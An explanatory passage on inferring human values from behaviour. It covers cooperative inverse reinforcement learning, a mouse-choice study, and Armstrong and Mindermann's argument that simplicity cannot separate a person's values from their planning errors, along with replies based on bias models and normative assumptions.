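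The model is a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward. Only the human knows what the reward depends on. Both choose actions, and the robot updates its beliefs about the reward as it watches the human. Since they share the reward, the human gains by making the robot's beliefs more accurate, and the robot gains by asking or waiting to learn more when its uncertainty matters.

In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and only the human knows θ. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

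Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are worth slightly more. A human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that assumes the human is working alone, and initially considers all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, infers that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It then makes 90 staples, bringing the total value to 46.9. If the human instead gives up 0.02 in the first step by making one of each, the robot can infer that the two are worth about the same and make 50 of each, bringing the total value to 51.

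The best way to demonstrate a task to a learner can therefore differ from the best way to do it. If both players reason this way, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. The robot takes this reasoning into account when it interprets the human's choice, so it learns more than it would from watching someone working alone.

The cooperative model suits a person training a household robot, who can find out what the robot learns from each demonstration. It is less useful for existing recordings, in which nobody was trying to teach. It also requires the human to know the reward parameters θ, and both players to agree on what each action means. Real people are often unsure what they want, and they may misunderstand how a machine learns. Cooperation gives the robot better evidence, but the robot still needs a model of the human to interpret it.

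### Separating values from mistakes

Zhu and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to study nine thirsty mice that could choose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. The rewarded side switched once a mouse had learned it. The method divided the mice's behaviour into three intentions. Under one, the mice stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that hadn't, and they chose correctly 86% of the time. Under the other two, they chose correctly 64% and 56% of the time.

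The mice probably wanted water throughout. But the method assumes that their choices are close to optimal for whichever reward is active, so it treats a change in strategy as a change in reward. A different method could have kept the reward fixed and attributed the poor choices to lapses of attention, or to the mice checking whether the water had moved. The choices alone aren't enough to tell which description is right.

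Armstrong and Mindermann turned this into a general argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), the published version of their earlier work. They divide an agent into a reward and a planner, which is any procedure that turns a reward into a policy. The planner can include all of the agent's biases, habits and errors.

If we assume nothing about how an agent plans, its behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. For every reward function, some planner would produce the observed behaviour, such as one that ignores the reward and does what the agent did. More recordings don't help, because this is true of any behaviour.

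Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Four explanations of the walker who always goes right in the corridor show the difficulty.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Take the step with the highest immediate reward | 1 for every step to the right |
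| Take the step with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for every step to the right |
| Go right, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| Look ahead and maximise the discounted total | 1 in square 3, 0 elsewhere |

Most people would choose the last explanation, but the first three can be made to fit any policy, however complicated. They need only a description of what the walker does and a short instruction that is the same for every agent.

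1. Running a planner on its reward produces the policy. Any explanation that fits the behaviour is therefore also a description of the policy, and it can't be shorter than the shortest such description, apart from a fixed allowance for the instruction to run it.

2. The first three explanations are as short as the policy's own description, again apart from a fixed allowance. So no explanation can be much simpler than they are.

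The correct explanation of a real person's behaviour would have to include both what the person values and how their planning goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this explanation is likely to be more complicated than the policy, because it separates values from planning errors and the policy doesn't. A preference for simplicity would then favour one of the empty explanations over the true one.

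The proof allows for a fixed number of extra bits, which depends on the programming language. In a language that made human-like planners very short to write, the correct explanation might be the shortest. But choosing that language would itself be an assumption about people. The second explanation in the table, which reverses both the planner and the reward, is particularly hard to rule out. The reversal adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity provides hardly any reason to believe that people seek what they value instead of avoiding it.

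### How far the replies go

The argument doesn't matter for applications where the machine only has to reproduce or predict behaviour in familiar conditions. Google Maps, for example, can suggest the routes people take whether they take them out of preference or habit. But a machine that is supposed to do better than the person has to identify which parts of the behaviour to improve on.

A second reply is that psychologists already know a lot about human errors, so the planner doesn't have to be arbitrary. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman use a model that includes false beliefs and a tendency to give in to immediate temptation. If someone sets out for a healthy café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way, the model can infer that the person preferred the café but was tempted. A model without temptation has to find a reward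 that makes the detour a sensible choice.

This helps when there is good evidence for a specific bias, but there is no complete list of human biases. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data. Learning the planner could be better than assuming the wrong one, but the loss from the approximations this required outweighed the gain. To avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, they also had to assume either that the demonstrator was close to optimal or that the reward was known in some tasks. The evidence for biases also depends on judgements about values. For example, psychologists call it a bias when an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something, because they assume that nobody's real preferences depend on that number.

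A third reply is to use other evidence. People can say what they want, and researchers can record brain activity or, with animals, create a need such as thirst. Such evidence helped to interpret the mouse and worm studies. But the theorem also applies to speech, because speech is behaviour. A planner that reverses every preference could also make a person lie about all of them, so the observer has to assume that people usually mean what they say. Brain recordings might let researchers distinguish two agents that behave identically but work differently inside. Researchers would still have to decide which brain activity counts as wanting something and which counts as a mistake in pursuing it.

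Inferring a person's values from their behaviour requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are judgements about what should count as the person's values. These can't be learned from observation alone. Examples are that people generally dislike pain, that sincere statements are evidence of preferences, and that a choice was a mistake if the person regrets it after learning the facts. People constantly make such assumptions about one another, which may be why inferring a friend's wishes seems easy.

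Adding normative assumptions is the most complete reply, and often a few weak ones are enough. For example, the driver mostly takes route A because he has barely heard of route C. An observer can tell him about C and record what he does next. If he switches and says he wishes he had known sooner, his earlier choices count as mistakes under the regret rule, and most people would agree. The rule is less help with someone who smokes every evening and regrets it every morning, because the choice and the regret conflict. A machine that serves this person needs a rule about which of the two to follow. More recordings won't provide that rule, so the machine's builders or the smoker will have to choose it.
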